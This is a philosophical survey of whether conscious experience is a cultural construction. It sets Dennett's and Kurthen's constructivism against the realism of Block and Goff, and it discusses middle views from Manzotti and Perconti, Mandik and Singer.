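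For Dennett, a content in the brain is conscious if it lasts and commands the brain's resources long enough to affect memory, speech and the control of behaviour. He calls this *cerebral celebrity*, because a conscious content has more influence on the rest of the brain than an unconscious one, much as a famous person is noticed by more people than an obscure one. Block had assumed that some contents achieve this simply because of how human brains develop. Dennett denied that humans are born with brains whose parts can influence one another that much, and held that the software makes this possible.

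He suggested that talking to oneself might help to bring this about. Someone used to asking others for help might one day ask a question aloud while alone, hear it, and find that they can answer it. The part of the brain that needed the information had no direct connection to the part that held it, but speaking and hearing the question connected them. If the trick is useful, it becomes a habit, and eventually the person can do it silently. A custom learned from other people has then changed which parts of the brain can draw on which information.

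Dennett also used research on snakes to show that a nervous system can work without much integration. A snake uses sight or heat sensors to strike a mouse, smell to find it afterward, and touch to find its head and swallow it. If the mouse drops dead in full view, the snake still follows the scent trail. A python with a mouse in its coils searches for the mouse by smell, although its body must carry information about where the mouse is. Dennett asked what, if anything, it is like to be the whole snake, rather than one of its parts. He proposed that humans are conscious because they have the integration that snakes lack, and that they acquire it gradually, largely from culture.

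The snake example makes it plausible that integration matters, but it does little to show that humans get their integration from culture. That integration might instead develop through ordinary growth, as teeth do. The story about talking to oneself describes one way culture could contribute, and Dennett offered it as a simple illustration to stimulate people's imaginations.

He also considered people raised in total isolation, with no language and no one to feed or cuddle them. Their case can be used to test whether experience needs a community, as Wittgenstein's readers use a solitary Crusoe to test whether language does. Block thought that people biologically like us would have experiences much like ours in any culture that met their basic needs. Dennett answered that the relevant case is people with no culture at all, and that it is not obvious that there would be much it was like for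 them to see or smell. He also asked whether it is obvious that there is something it is like to be an eight-month fetus.

The disagreement depends on Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Someone who accepts the distinction can grant that language transforms a person's access to information and still hold that an isolated person's toothache would hurt. Dennett rejected the distinction. He argued that a pain must be a pain *to* someone, so phenomenal consciousness already involves some kind of access, and he saw no reason to think the feeling could stay the same while the access changed. If that is right, whatever creates the access also creates the experience, and Dennett concluded that consciousness is "in part, a cultural creation".

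### When seeming is enough

Dennett's rejection of the distinction amounts to denying that a state can be conscious independently of what else is going on in the person. Rorty made this the central issue in *Daniel Dennett on Intrinsicality* (1998), first published in 1993 under a different title, where he considers whether being conscious is an intrinsic or a relational property of a state. A banknote's mass is intrinsic to it, but its value depends on what people will accept in exchange for it, and a note can lose all its value without changing physically. If being conscious is like having mass, a brain state is conscious or not regardless of anything else. If it is like having value, a state could be conscious in one person while a similar state in another was not, because the two people differed in the rest of what they thought and said.

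Rorty sided with Dennett. He pointed out that the followers of Copernicus did not have to explain why the sun moves, only why people believed it did. In the same way, he argued, philosophers need only explain why people believe in qualia, and his explanation was that people adopted certain metaphors for talking about themselves. Similarly, he said, people believed in witches because of their picture of the cosmos.

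These comparisons support a different conclusion from the ones with money and baseball. Belief in witches created no witches, but shared beliefs about banknotes do give them value. A constructivist about experience needs qualia to be like money, something real that culture has produced. If qualia are like witches, culture has produced only a mistaken belief in them.

One reason to think that culture can create experience is that seeming to have an experience appears to be enough for having it. A toothache that seems to hurt does hurt, whereas a woman can seem to be a witch without being one. In a 1993 reply to Rorty, Dennett held that the difference between how things are "for me" and how they are in themselves breaks down only for the observer's own mind. He wrote that whether Lee Harvey Oswald and Jack Ruby were in league is a matter of fact, even if nobody ever finds out.

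The neuroscientist and philosopher Martin Kurthen and two colleagues built an argument on this point. Kurthen, Grunwald and Elger (1999), in *Consciousness as a social construction*, were replying to Block, who had ridiculed the idea that experience might require concepts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For experience, being is the same as seeming. There is nothing more to what an ache is like than how it seems to the person who has it.
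2. How a state seems to a person depends on how the person's whole mind takes it.
3. How the mind takes it depends partly on the person's language and on the history of their community.
4. So experience may itself be a cultural product.

Kurthen had already worked out the second and third steps in *On the prospects of a naturalistic theory of phenomenal consciousness* (1995), parts of which Murphy (2024) quotes and discusses in *The Sociology and History of Qualia*. Kurthen argues that the way a person interprets an experience can alter it, because qualia occur in the same "total cognitive system" that makes judgements about them. He considers the natural objection that these judgements only describe qualia without changing them, and finds it short-sighted. He adds that such an effect would be familiar, since what people know and expect already influences how the things they perceive appear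 to them.

An example from Dennett, which Block repeats, shows how this might happen. Suppose someone discovers a lost Bach cantata whose first seven notes match those of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". Listeners today could not hear it as people in Bach's Leipzig would have, because they cannot help hearing the start of a Christmas song, and this seems to change what the experience is like.

Kurthen therefore thinks it unhelpful to treat the ways things seem to us as stable elements of an inner life. He describes them as "rather ephemeral phenomena" that depend on cultural, historical, evolutionary and linguistic conditions and can change when any of those conditions changes. He calls the opposing view, that qualia are given independently of culture, "cultural transcendentalism", which is a form of realism about experience.

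The strength of the argument depends on the word "seem", which can mean two things. Saying that a tooth seems to hurt may just mean that it hurts. In that case the first step is hard to deny, but the second is in doubt, because a baby's tooth seems to hurt, and it is far from clear that this depends on how the baby's mind takes it. Or "seem" may refer to what a person judges or is inclined to judge. In that case the second and third steps are plausible, since people learn from others how to judge their sensations, but the first is in doubt. Sellars denied it because he thought that babies have sensations before they can judge them.

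Kurthen answers that having an experience and judging it are too closely connected within one system to be separated. The cantata partly supports him, but the Leipzigers and modern listeners both hear seven notes, and the example gives no reason to think that someone with no musical culture would hear nothing.

### Affecting and creating

For this reason a critic can accept everything said about the cantata and still hold that culture *affects* experience without creating it. Kurthen and colleagues distinguish things like cancer from things like responsibility. A tumour grows whether or not anyone has a word for it. But a person is responsible for a debt only where people have a practice of holding one another responsible, and the concept is part of that practice. If experience is like cancer, it existed before people had a concept of it, but if it is like responsibility, people could not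 have had it before they had the relevant concepts.

They also reply that affecting something and creating it differ only by degree. Suppose a community's ways of talking changed how sharp an ache was, then how unpleasant it was, then whether people felt it in the tooth or the whole head. After enough changes, it would be natural to say that the community had made the ache what it is.

The claim about degrees seems right about *causing*, since there may be no sharp line between altering an ache a great deal and producing a new one. But responsibility and money depend on culture in another way, because they consist partly in what people do and think. Banknotes would be mere paper if everyone forgot about money. Smoking is also a custom, and it can cause a tumour where there would have been none, but the tumour would remain even if everyone forgot that people had ever smoked. So culture could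 be the whole cause of something without constituting any part of it. The claim about degrees therefore cannot show that experience depends on culture in the way responsibility does rather than the way cancer does. Only the premise that being is seeming could show that, and only if seeming is a matter of judging. In his reply, *Ridiculing social constructivism about phenomenal consciousness*, Block (1999) accepts that culture influences experience but denies that it constitutes experience even in part.

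A constructivist could make the weaker claim that culture causes experience. Sleutels points out that some biological things owe a great deal to culture. The viruses that cause AIDS, influenza and SARS evolved as they did partly because of air travel, sanitation and medicine, which influenced even their genes. He suggests that the nervous system, which also changes quickly in response to its surroundings, might become conscious in a similar way. This version is closer to Dennett's story about talking to oneself. It implies that a person raised in total isolation might feel nothing, while a sailor shipwrecked as an adult would still be able to feel toothache for life, because the sailor's brain would already have the necessary organisation.

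Every version of the view requires a real cause, and Kurthen and colleagues concede that a cultural cause of experience "has not yet been shown". They aim to show that constructivism is a possibility worth taking seriously, against Block's charge that it is ridiculous. The cantata and the evidence about ancient texts fall well short of showing that experience began with culture.

### What this could do to the explanatory gap

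Kurthen and colleagues were interested in this possibility because of the explanatory gap, the subject of their *Will there be a neuroscientific theory of consciousness?* (1998). A year later they proposed that if current theories cannot close the gap, one might *dissolve* it by showing that the demand for an explanation rests on a mistake or need not arise. If experience is a cultural product, the gap might dissolve in two ways.

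One way to respond to the hard problem is to widen the explanation beyond the brain. Levine argued that nobody can deduce how pain feels from the firing of C-fibres. Nobody can deduce what a banknote is worth from its paper and ink either, but this does not make money mysterious, because how people use banknotes explains the rest. If experience consists partly in social facts, a theory restricted to one person's brain would inevitably be incomplete, and the missing part would be in that person's language and history.

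The other way depends on the possibility that experience will change. If people's experiences seem private and inexplicable because their culture has taught them to see their own states that way, a different culture might teach people to see them differently. Kurthen regards the special philosophical importance that people now attach to experience as a modern and somewhat narcissistic tendency, though Murphy notes that a problem can be real even if people dwell on it for unflattering reasons. On the constructivist view, a community without this tendency might lack both the belief that experience is inexplicable and the kind of experience that prompts it. Rorty's Antipodeans, who talk about their C-fibres where others talk about pain, could be such a community if their way of talking has changed what they feel as well as what they call it.

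## The view that experience is given before any description

An Antipodean child who touches a hot stove shouts about C-fibres. Most people would say that the child first feels what any other child would feel, and then shouts about it in whatever vocabulary the child has. This attitude underlies the label "cultural transcendentalism", which Murphy reports from Kurthen's 1995 chapter. The label is rare, and philosophers usually speak of realism, as Kind (2001) does in *Qualia Realism*.

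Murphy links the position to Immanuel Kant's "thing in itself", meaning a thing as it is apart from anyone's knowledge of it. The comparison only partly fits, because Kant thought that nobody could know things in themselves, whereas many realists think that qualia are what each person knows best. Since constructivists also believe in experience, realists have to defend its independence as well as its existence. On their view, how an ache feels does not depend on how the sufferer came to talk about it.

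### A datum in its own right

Philip Goff, a British philosopher who thinks that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter, takes its existence to be beyond dispute. In *A Post-Galilean Paradigm* (2019), he calls consciousness "a datum in its own right", which a theory has to account for in addition to everything that observation and experiment reveal. He says that a physical theory that fit every observation but had no place for consciousness could not be true, because it would leave out something that everyone is immediately aware of.

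He thinks this makes consciousness unusual. Scientists often postulate things they cannot observe to explain things they can. With consciousness, the thing to be explained is itself unobservable, since nobody can look into a head and see a feeling. Neuroscientists can scan people's brains, ask them what they feel, and find, for example, that hunger goes with certain activity in the hypothalamus. Someone then has to explain why. Goff (2023), in *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research*, concludes that explaining consciousness is not a purely scientific question.

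Goff's datum counts against some opponents of realism more than others. It counts against Rorty's comparison of qualia with witches, which implies that philosophers need only explain why people believe in qualia. Goff admires Dennett for seeing the choice clearly and denying the datum. But a constructivist like Kurthen can accept the datum and add that culture produced it. Similarly, people's certainty that money exists doesn't show whether money could exist without a community.

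Murphy doubts that anyone can separate the datum of experience from what people have written and said about it. He remarks that someone who starts to use the word "qualia" is no longer a layperson about qualia. As he recognises, a realist can reply that philosophers introduced the word for something that already existed.

Goff's history gives the critic a slightly better argument. Before Galileo, he says, people thought that redness was on the surface of the tomato and spiciness was in the paprika. Galileo moved both into the soul so that mathematics could describe what was left. So the belief that spiciness belongs to the experience and not to the food has a history. The realist will answer that spicy food burned people's tongues the same way before and after Galileo. Goff's datum doesn't establish this, because it concerns only what people are aware of now.

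### Feet, money and leukaemia

Ned Block's case against Dennett is more useful to the realist here. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) examined what the claim that consciousness is a cultural construction would mean for each of several things people call consciousness.

Block argued that if culture created phenomenal consciousness, there may once have been people with the same genes as ours whose meals and sex lives felt like nothing at all to them. Each of us would have been like them if we had not picked up certain concepts while growing up. Block's response was "Ridiculous!" If culture created access consciousness, there could have been people biologically like us whose perceptions were never available for reasoning or for the rational control of action. He saw no reason to take this seriously either, since much simpler animals have such access and presumably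 lack any concept of it.

Block allowed that Dennett's claim begins to make sense for the ability to think about one's own states, such as the thought that one's leg hurts. Whether people ever lacked this ability is at least an empirical question, though Dennett had offered no evidence that they did. Some kinds of self-consciousness certainly need culture, since nobody could think of themselves as the chairman of a department in a society without departments, but Block called this a banality. He concluded that Dennett's thesis is false of experience and true only of something much less interesting, and that it seems both bold and true only to readers who confuse the different meanings of "consciousness".

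Block accepted that culture affects experience. He said it takes training to have the experience that a great wine can give. But he compared experience to feet, which culture affects without creating. People who have gone barefoot in the Himalayas all their lives have different feet from people who wear tight shoes for eighteen hours a day. Replying to his commentators, he used the example of Chinese women's bound feet in the nineteenth century. This example is better because it answers the suggestion that there is no sharp line between affecting something and creating it. Foot-binding deformed the bones themselves, so a community had made those feet what they were, but the feet had to exist before anyone could bind them. In the same way, a community might determine nearly everything about how an ache feels without being the reason that it hurts.

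Dennett complained that this criticism begged the question, since it relied on a distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness that he rejected. Block replied that his point would hold even if the two differed only in degree, with some mental contents carrying more information and having more influence than others. Dennett would then have to specify which degrees culture creates. If he meant the richest contents, such as the colours and shapes on a page, Block thought the evidence was against him, and cited Eleanor Rosch's 1973 finding that the Dani, who have only two colour words, represented colours much as English speakers do. This part of Block's reply depends on the results of colour experiments, but his demand that Dennett specify the degrees does not.

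Kurthen and his colleagues had contrasted cancer with responsibility. In his 1999 reply, Block contrasted leukaemia with money. The American philosopher John Searle explains money by *collective intentionality*, attitudes that people hold together, as a "we". Certain pieces of paper are money because people jointly accept them as money. Leukaemia existed before anyone had a concept of it and doesn't depend on such acceptance, and Block thinks the same is true of pain.

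Forgery gives a way to tell causing from constituting. A perfect forgery matches a genuine banknote in every physical detail but is not money, because it lacks the right connection to a bank and to the people who trust the bank. Suppose two people with toothache have bodies that match in every detail, but live among speakers of different languages. If culture only causes experience, their aches must feel the same, even if different histories led to them. If culture constitutes experience, their aches might differ because of facts about other people, as the banknote and the forgery do. Few readers will find it credible that a toothache could depend on the neighbours in this way. Dennett's story about talking to oneself and the case of the cantata don't support the idea, because both describe custom rearranging a brain.

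Calling a view ridiculous is not much of an argument by itself, and Block gives no proof that pain is like leukaemia. He relies on readers being surer that early humans felt something than of any premise a constructivist could offer, which is a reasonable way to argue. But "ridiculous" fits the claim about constitution much better than it fits Sleutels's weaker suggestion that culture may have caused changes in the nervous system without which nobody would feel anything. That suggestion may well be false, but it is a causal hypothesis that evidence could count for or against.

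### Two senses of "taking"

Kurthen's argument for constructivism relies on how a person "takes" an experience, which is supposed to connect what an ache is like with the person's language and history. Block's second objection is that "taking" has two senses here, much as "seem" does in the principle that being is seeming. How someone takes an ache can mean what the ache is like for them, or it can mean what they believe about it, for instance that it is a punishment or that a dentist could cure it.

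The constructivist argues that an ache's character depends on how the person takes it, and that people learn from others how to take their aches. If "take" means "feel", the first premise is obvious, but the second assumes the conclusion, that people learn from others how their aches feel. If it means "form beliefs about", the second premise is obvious, but the first becomes the large claim that what an ache is like depends on what the sufferer believes about it.

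A constructivist could try to repair the argument by defending the large claim directly and holding that an experience is however the person judges it to be. Dennett considered this idea in *Quining Qualia*. On this view, a judgement creates the quality, just as Dostoevsky made Raskolnikov's hair light brown by writing that it was. The person could no more be mistaken about the quality than Dostoevsky could about the hair. But Dennett warned that such qualities would be akin to fictions, whereas defenders of qualia want them to be facts that a science would have to explain. The repair doesn't help constructivists either, because they wanted to show that culture produces something as real as money, and this view would make a toothache more like a fictional character.

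Block also argued that judgement and feeling are separate. If he came to know the state of his liver directly, without inference or observation, his liver would not start to feel like anything, so knowing about an inner state is not enough to make it felt. Such knowledge does not seem necessary either. He saw no reason to deny that a dog in pain is suffering, even if it has no thought about the pain. He added that his pain the day before had felt quite different from his present one, though he could not put the difference into words. A constructivist may answer that he still judged the two pains to be different.

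Block's charge depends on "taking" having two possible meanings. Dennett rejects the distinction behind this, and Baßler, in *Qualia Explained Away*, describes a later paper in which Dennett urges scientists to abandon it too. So realists need a case in which either the feeling or the belief is clearly present without the other.

Block gives the example of an injured player who convinces himself that it does not hurt. Suppose that he limps, winces whenever he puts weight on the leg, and sincerely tells everyone that he feels fine. It is natural to say that he is in pain and has a false belief about it. His determination to ignore the pain might also have made it fade, and Block has no reason to deny that a belief can affect pain in this way. But the constructivist has to say that once the player has the belief, there is no further question whether it hurts. This is hard to accept, but largely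 because the player is wincing, and there are cases where nothing in a person's behaviour contradicts what the person believes.

### The coffee tasters

The best-known case of this kind comes from Dennett. Chase and Sanborn are tasters for the coffee company Maxwell House, responsible for making sure its coffee tastes the same year after year. After six years Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys it. He says the coffee tastes just as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and doesn't like that taste any more. Sanborn has stopped liking the coffee too, but he says his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste. He thinks something must have gone wrong with his taste buds, or with some other part of him that analyses tastes, because the coffee no longer tastes that way to him.

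If experience is independent of what people believe about it, either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase too, so gradually that he hasn't noticed, while his standards have stayed the same. The taste may be the same for Sanborn, but seem different because his standards have changed, just as an old classroom desk seems smaller to someone who has grown. Or each man's taste experience and standards may both have changed a little. The question is then what fact determines which of these happened.

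Dennett accepts that tests could help. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, there is little reason to trust his memory over six years. If he does very well, and knows a lot about coffee styles, his story gains support. A fault early in the nerve pathways from Sanborn's tongue would support Sanborn's story. But every test relies on what the men say and do, which depends on both how the coffee tastes to them and how they react to the taste. Tests might reveal a large change in one of these, but they could not show that the taste had changed slightly and that Chase's standards had changed slightly less than he thinks.

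Dennett then makes the case harder. A surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Over time he adapts, until he talks and behaves exactly as he did before the operation. Suppose physiologists find that the adaptation took place where his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. There are two ways to describe what happened:

- Sugar still tastes wrong to Chase, but his memories have changed to match, so he no longer notices.
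- The comparison with memory takes place before the experience arises, and sugar tastes sweet to him again.

Dennett argues that no physiological detail would settle which of these descriptions is right. Chase could not tell either, since everything would seem the same to him in both cases. So if there is a fact about whether the taste of sugar has returned, Chase is in no better position to know it than he is to know whether he has a fever without a thermometer. Qualia would then lack one of the four properties traditionally ascribed to them, that people know them directly.

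Chase might instead give up his claim that the taste has stayed the same. When he tells his wife his story, she answers, "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!" An experienced beer drinker might agree, arguing that nobody would ever have got used to beer if it had gone on tasting as it did at the first sip. But if disliking the coffee changes how it tastes, the taste consists partly in Chase's reactions and so is not intrinsic. "We have to ask Chase which way he wants to go," Dennett writes. Neither answer is obvious, and he takes this as a sign that the ordinary idea of how things taste to us is confused.

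### What a realist can say about Chase

The realist answers that the deciding fact is whether drinking the coffee is now like what it was six years ago. Chase may have forgotten how it used to taste, and the physiologists may never find out, but this does not show that there is no fact to know. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on the morning he died, even though nobody will ever learn what it was.

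This is a fair reply to the blind tastings but is weaker against the surgery. Everyone understands what would have settled the number of Caesar's hairs, but in the surgical case Dennett stipulates that the physiologists know everything they could want to know about Chase's brain, and the question is still open.

Block thinks it is nearly always a mistake to suppose that nobody could ever find evidence about something. His example is the seemingly untestable idea that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false traces of a longer past. He argues that certain theories in cosmology would make this probable, so evidence against those theories is evidence that the past is real. He suggests that scientists could study experience in a similar way. They would start with clear cases, where people's behaviour shows what they are aware of, and use them to find out what experience is in the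 brain. Francis Crick, for example, proposed that it is activity circulating between one layer of the cortex and the thalamus. Once such a theory was well established, scientists could apply it to unclear cases, preferring the explanation that needed the fewest ad hoc assumptions.

In Chase's case, this means finding out whether the circuits for experience come before or after the comparison with memory. Dennett anticipated this proposal, saying that physiologists may find some useful property and call it "qualia", but Chase could complain that it is not what he was talking about. Whether his complaint is fair depends on whether the theory explains why activity in those circuits should feel like anything. Block says the theory would be most useful once scientists understood this and so had closed the explanatory gap. Until then, the realist can say what sort of fact would decide the surgical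 case, but not how anyone would establish it.

Realists can also give up qualia in the strict sense, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, is sometimes all that deniers of qualia mean to deny. They don't need to think that anyone's memory for tastes is infallible, or even good, only that the coffee tastes some way to Chase now, whatever he says about it later. Dennett replies that "I know how it is with me right now" is an idle boast if nothing follows from it. But something does follow, since Chase knows that he finds the coffee unpleasant and can compare this sip with the last one.

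Even if Chase's wife is right that how the coffee tastes to him consists partly in his dislike of it, it doesn't follow that the taste depends on his culture, as the constructivist needs it to. Dennett's own example of a relational taste is phenol-thio-urea, a chemical that is very bitter to about three quarters of humanity and tasteless to everyone else. The difference is genetic, so a taste can depend on the taster's reactions without depending on anyone's customs. Chase's dislike may come from custom, since he presumably learned his sophistication from other tasters, but it is still a state of Chase. Someone who matched him in every bodily detail would share his dislike, and therefore the taste, whatever that person's culture, so culture would be only an indirect cause of the taste.

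### "Only descriptions"

A realist can accept that descriptions sometimes change experiences. Chase's coffee may taste different now that he has learned to talk like an expert, and the player's leg may feel different when he tells himself firmly that it is fine. A realist who replies that Chase and his wife have produced only descriptions of the taste, whatever they conclude, risks overlooking this. Kurthen complains in *On the prospects of a naturalistic theory of phenomenal consciousness* that this sort of reply is short-sighted, which is a good warning. But the relation Kurthen describes, in the passages that Murphy quotes, is one of influence, and Block freely grants influence. In his 1995 reply to the philosopher Jaap van Brakel, Block argued that what an experience represents is bound up with what it is like, and that nobody should doubt that culture can affect what it represents.

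Murphy asks the realist to describe qualia in themselves, and predicts that any answer will be one more judgement about qualia. That is true, but it is equally true of leukaemia, which we can also describe only in words. The difference is that physicians can check what they say about leukaemia against a patient's blood, which is the same whatever the patient or the physician believes. If Goff is right that nobody can observe experience from outside, there is no equivalent of the blood test, and Block's comparison loses some of its force. If Block is right that there can be public evidence about experience, the comparison holds, but researchers have yet to find most of that evidence. For now, the realist has good reason to say that the player's leg hurts, but no agreed way to settle how Chase's coffee tastes.

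Block also leaves open whether experience itself is relational. Another commentator, the philosopher Jennifer Church, had argued that his notion of phenomenal consciousness was confused because it treated experience as intrinsic and also as the experience of a self, which must involve relations to other states. Block answered that a concept can lack features that the thing itself has. The concept of water has nothing to do with molecules, although water consists of them. Similarly, he said, our concept of experience involves no relation to other states, but experience could turn out to be relational.

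If so, we cannot tell which relations matter by reflecting on what a toothache is like, any more than people could discover hydrogen by reflecting on the word "water". Perhaps all of them hold within one person's brain. The idea that some extend to other people seems absurd because of our concept of pain, which is a poor guide to what pain consists in. Testimony from someone who remembers life before language, as Helen Keller did, could show at most whether words help to cause experience. To support the claim that culture constitutes experience, a constructivist would need two people with matching nervous systems who felt different things because of the communities they lived in, and nobody has explained how anyone could detect such a difference.

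## The view that experience is real but the puzzle about qualia comes from language and social life

On this middle view, realists are right that a toothache hurts whether or not the sufferer has a word for it, but people have created the puzzle about it. The belief that an ache is a private inner object beyond explanation is separate from the ache itself, and comes from the way people talk or from what their community has taught them about minds. The view differs from constructivism, because culture does not produce the ache, and from illusionism, on which phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist.

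Four accounts of this kind trace the puzzle to different sources: grammar and intellectual history, philosophers' jargon, the social origins of the idea of a self, and the limits of communication. Critics can object to each that someone with a toothache might learn exactly why people find the pain puzzling and still not know why it hurts. This objection is stronger against some of the accounts than others.

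### Having a pain

English uses the verb "have" for both toothaches and cars. Manzotti and Perconti (2026), in *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, argue that this way of speaking encourages people to treat an episode as a thing. A toothache is a process that gets stronger and weaker while it lasts, but the noun lets a speaker treat it as one stable item that can be compared with last week's ache or described to a dentist. Manzotti and Perconti call this the "object-file effect". The verb "have" also implies an owner, whose mind then seems to contain the item.

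Manzotti and Perconti regard most of this as useful. People who can name their pains can ask for help, and others can question or correct what they say. A patient who has called an ache "stabbing" may also remember it as stabbing and expect the next one to stab, so the ache becomes more distinct in memory than the original process was. But Manzotti and Perconti deny that a noun creates the pain, and they think creatures without language plainly respond to qualitative differences. They think people are wrong to infer that because the noun is convenient, it must name a self-contained private item.

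Wittgenstein's diarist wanted a *kind* of sensation that nobody else could recognise, which would be a quale in Dennett's strict sense. On Manzotti and Perconti's account there are no such kinds, and they keep only a modest part of the idea. A particular ache is private because it happens in one body and only that person undergoes it. Whether it is a burning pain or a stabbing one depends on contrasts that people learn from one another. So a sufferer has a special standing to say that something is wrong, but may still misidentify it, for example by taking fear for anger.

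Grammar is only part of their explanation. They also point out that a human mind keeps track of itself as well as the world, so "red there" becomes "I see red". The second description helps people plan and tell others what they have seen. But people cannot observe the processes that lead to the state of seeing red, so the state seems simple and immediate. Even speakers of a language without the verb "have" would presumably feel some of the same temptation to believe in inner objects.

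The rest of the explanation is historical. Manzotti and Perconti describe a Western habit of looking for truth within the individual, from Augustine's confessions to the Romantics. Descartes divided the world into thinking substance and extended substance, and once scientists described the extended part in impersonal terms, felt qualities seemed to belong somewhere else. Later naturalists stopped believing in the soul but kept the idea of a private place for feelings. A more recent cause is that neuroscientists looking for the brain activity that goes with consciousness borrow the word "qualia" from philosophers to name what that activity correlates with, and philosophers then cite the neuroscience as evidence that qualia exist.

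Manzotti and Perconti call this history "diagnostic, not probative" because it does not refute realism about experience. People can hold a true belief for bad reasons, so Manzotti and Perconti need other arguments against strict qualia. One is a dilemma about causes. If the quale of red affects what a person says and remembers, it belongs to the causal workings that scientists study, and it is unclear what calling it private and ineffable adds. If it affects nothing, it cannot be why anyone talks about it. They also compare qualia with dark matter. Dark matter may not exist, but physicists introduced it to explain certain gravitational effects, so they know what would count for or against it. By contrast, a defender of strict qualia could dismiss anything a neuroscientist found as a mere correlate.

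They prefer a relational view, in which a banana's yellow is a property the fruit has in relation to a living body in a certain light, and there is no second yellow inside the viewer.

The argument about grammar is weaker than it looks. English speakers also say they "have" birthdays, colds and second chances, and nobody takes a birthday for a private inner object. They can say "my tooth hurts", which reports the ache without a noun for it. So something about feelings besides the grammar must explain why "pain" misleads people and "birthday" does not. Manzotti and Perconti can point to the way a mind keeps track of itself, but then self-tracking is the main explanation and grammar only reinforces it.

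The main objection is that the hard problem doesn't depend on the strict sense of "qualia". In a passage quoted in White's *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, Chalmers says that the problem arises just as strongly if consciousness turns out not to be intrinsic, ineffable or non-physical, because there is still "no explanation of why there is something it is like to be us". For example, a toothache would still hurt even if it were describable, relational and entirely bodily. Manzotti and Perconti agree that "something needs explaining", and they don't claim to have a complete relational theory. Such a theory would have to specify which relations between a body and the world involve feeling, since some don't, such as the narrowing of a pupil in bright light.

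### A word without a definition

Manzotti and Perconti think they know what a strict quale would be, and they think none exist. The American philosopher Pete Mandik doubts that philosophers have said enough about qualia for anyone to deny that they exist. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), he criticizes the word "phenomenal" and related terms.

Mandik says that mathematicians and physicists define their technical terms, whereas philosophers explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "qualitative" by "feely", "feely" by "what-it's-like", and "what-it's-like" by "phenomenal" again. The ordinary meanings of these words don't help. In everyday English people feel temperatures and textures, but "feel" doesn't mark the difference between seeing blue and seeing green. Pop stars sing about what it's like to fall in love, but Mandik sees little sign that they are ascribing a special kind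 of property to their mental states. Like Hacker, he finds the philosophers' phrase "there is something it's like" a suspicious departure from ordinary usage.

A realist may explain qualia by telling readers to look inward and notice properties like *that*. Mandik replies with Wittgenstein's beetle, since different realists may be pointing at different things or at nothing. Illusionists have a harder time explaining the term because they think there is nothing inside to point at, yet they must say what people are under an illusion of.

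Mandik also doubts whether the supposed illusion is an illusion at all. Illusions are systematic. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal to a great many people, and a magician can make a ball seem to vanish even for an audience that doesn't believe in magic. But when Mandik looks at something green, his experience doesn't seem to him to violate any law of nature. He thinks experience seems strange when someone attends to a vivid blue while thinking about brain processes and wonders how the one could be the other, which takes a philosophical education. He suspects that it is only a "weird belief that certain philosophically educated individuals claim to hold".

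He recommends *qualia quietism*, the view that the terms "qualia" and "phenomenal properties" have so little content that it is uninformative to assert or deny that such things exist. He declines to say what the two sides are arguing about. He accepts the phrase "conscious experience" when it has a functional meaning. For example, a person can tell whether they saw or felt that a piece of metal was hot, and he doesn't object to saying that the experience seemed tactile rather than visual to them. Manzotti and Perconti concede more, since they hold that experiences differ qualitatively in a way that needs explaining.

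Mandik attributes the puzzle to philosophers' professional vocabulary. His view is easier to test than the historical one because it implies that people who have not studied philosophy do not find their experiences anomalous. He offers little evidence for this beyond his own case.

His complaint about definitions is weaker than he suggests. Modern geometers can leave "point" and "line" undefined because their axioms settle how to use the words. Philosophers have no axioms for "phenomenal", but they can explain it with contrasts, such as the one Block drew with his case of the unnoticed drill. Doubtology's Substack post *Kanting qualia* uses another contrast, taken from Kant, and defines phenomenal properties as the properties that things have as they appear to someone, as opposed to however things are apart from anyone's experience. These properties need not be ineffable or non-physical,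 and denying them would mean saying that the world does not appear to anyone in any way.

A sequel, Doubtology's *Qualifying Qualia*, reports Mandik's response that the defence fails because it is circular, trivial and vacuous and leads to an infinite regress. The charge of triviality has some force. According to the first post, a creature to which nothing appeared could tell a tomato from a potato only by luck, so no zombie could match a person's abilities. The Kantian definition therefore gives "phenomenal" a meaning, but it makes phenomenal properties necessary for ordinary abilities. Chalmers needs a meaning that would allow a creature to have all those abilities without experience.

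The more serious objection to quietism is that people can state the puzzle without any of the words Mandik complains about. A patient whose anaesthetic has worn off might ask the dentist, "Why does the drilling hurt, instead of just making me pull my head away?" Mandik can answer that "hurt" has a functional meaning here, so an account of nerves, attention and behaviour would answer the question. If the patient says that this is not what they were asking, Mandik will expect them to explain what they meant in one of the suspect words, but they can just say "hurt" again. Quietism is persuasive about philosophical jargon, but it does not settle whether "hurt" means more than a function, which realists and their critics already disagreed about.

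### An invisible agent

If Mandik is right, the puzzle is about as old as the vocabulary used to describe it. Wolf Singer, a neuroscientist in Frankfurt, thinks the puzzle goes back to when people first came to see themselves as more than bodies. In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2019), he argued from four premises that neuroscientists cannot close the explanatory gap by studying only individual brains.

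The first is that perception depends on *priors*, the assumptions and stored knowledge that the brain uses to interpret and fill out sparse signals from the senses. Some of this knowledge comes from evolution through the genes, some from early childhood and some from later learning. People can often recall and question what they learned late, but they are unaware of what evolution and early development gave them, so they take the resulting perceptions for granted. Singer assumes the same holds when people perceive themselves.

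The second premise is that people who can model one another's minds and talk about what they find create things that no single brain could produce. Singer imagines cave dwellers sharing food around a fire. Some of them notice that one member is greedier than the rest. Once enough of them have noticed this, confirmed it with one another and named it, greed becomes something they can all perceive in a person, although nobody can see or touch it. Singer borrows Searle's term "social realities" for such things and counts fairness, shame, status and laws among them.

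Third, Singer proposes that social realities become priors that shape perception. Children who grow up among people who talk about honour and shame find them as real as stones. Because they perceive both tangible and intangible things, they find it natural to believe that mind and matter are separate substances.

The fourth premise applies this to the self. People notice their decisions and feelings but cannot perceive their own neurons at work. When they look for a cause, they postulate an invisible agent that the laws of nature do not constrain, because they are used to invisible things that influence behaviour. They find that others have reached the same conclusion, and they name the agent. The idea then becomes a prior itself, so people perceive themselves as partly immaterial, an impression that religion and education strengthen. Because people attribute their feelings to the immaterial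 part, it seems to them that no material process could account for a feeling.

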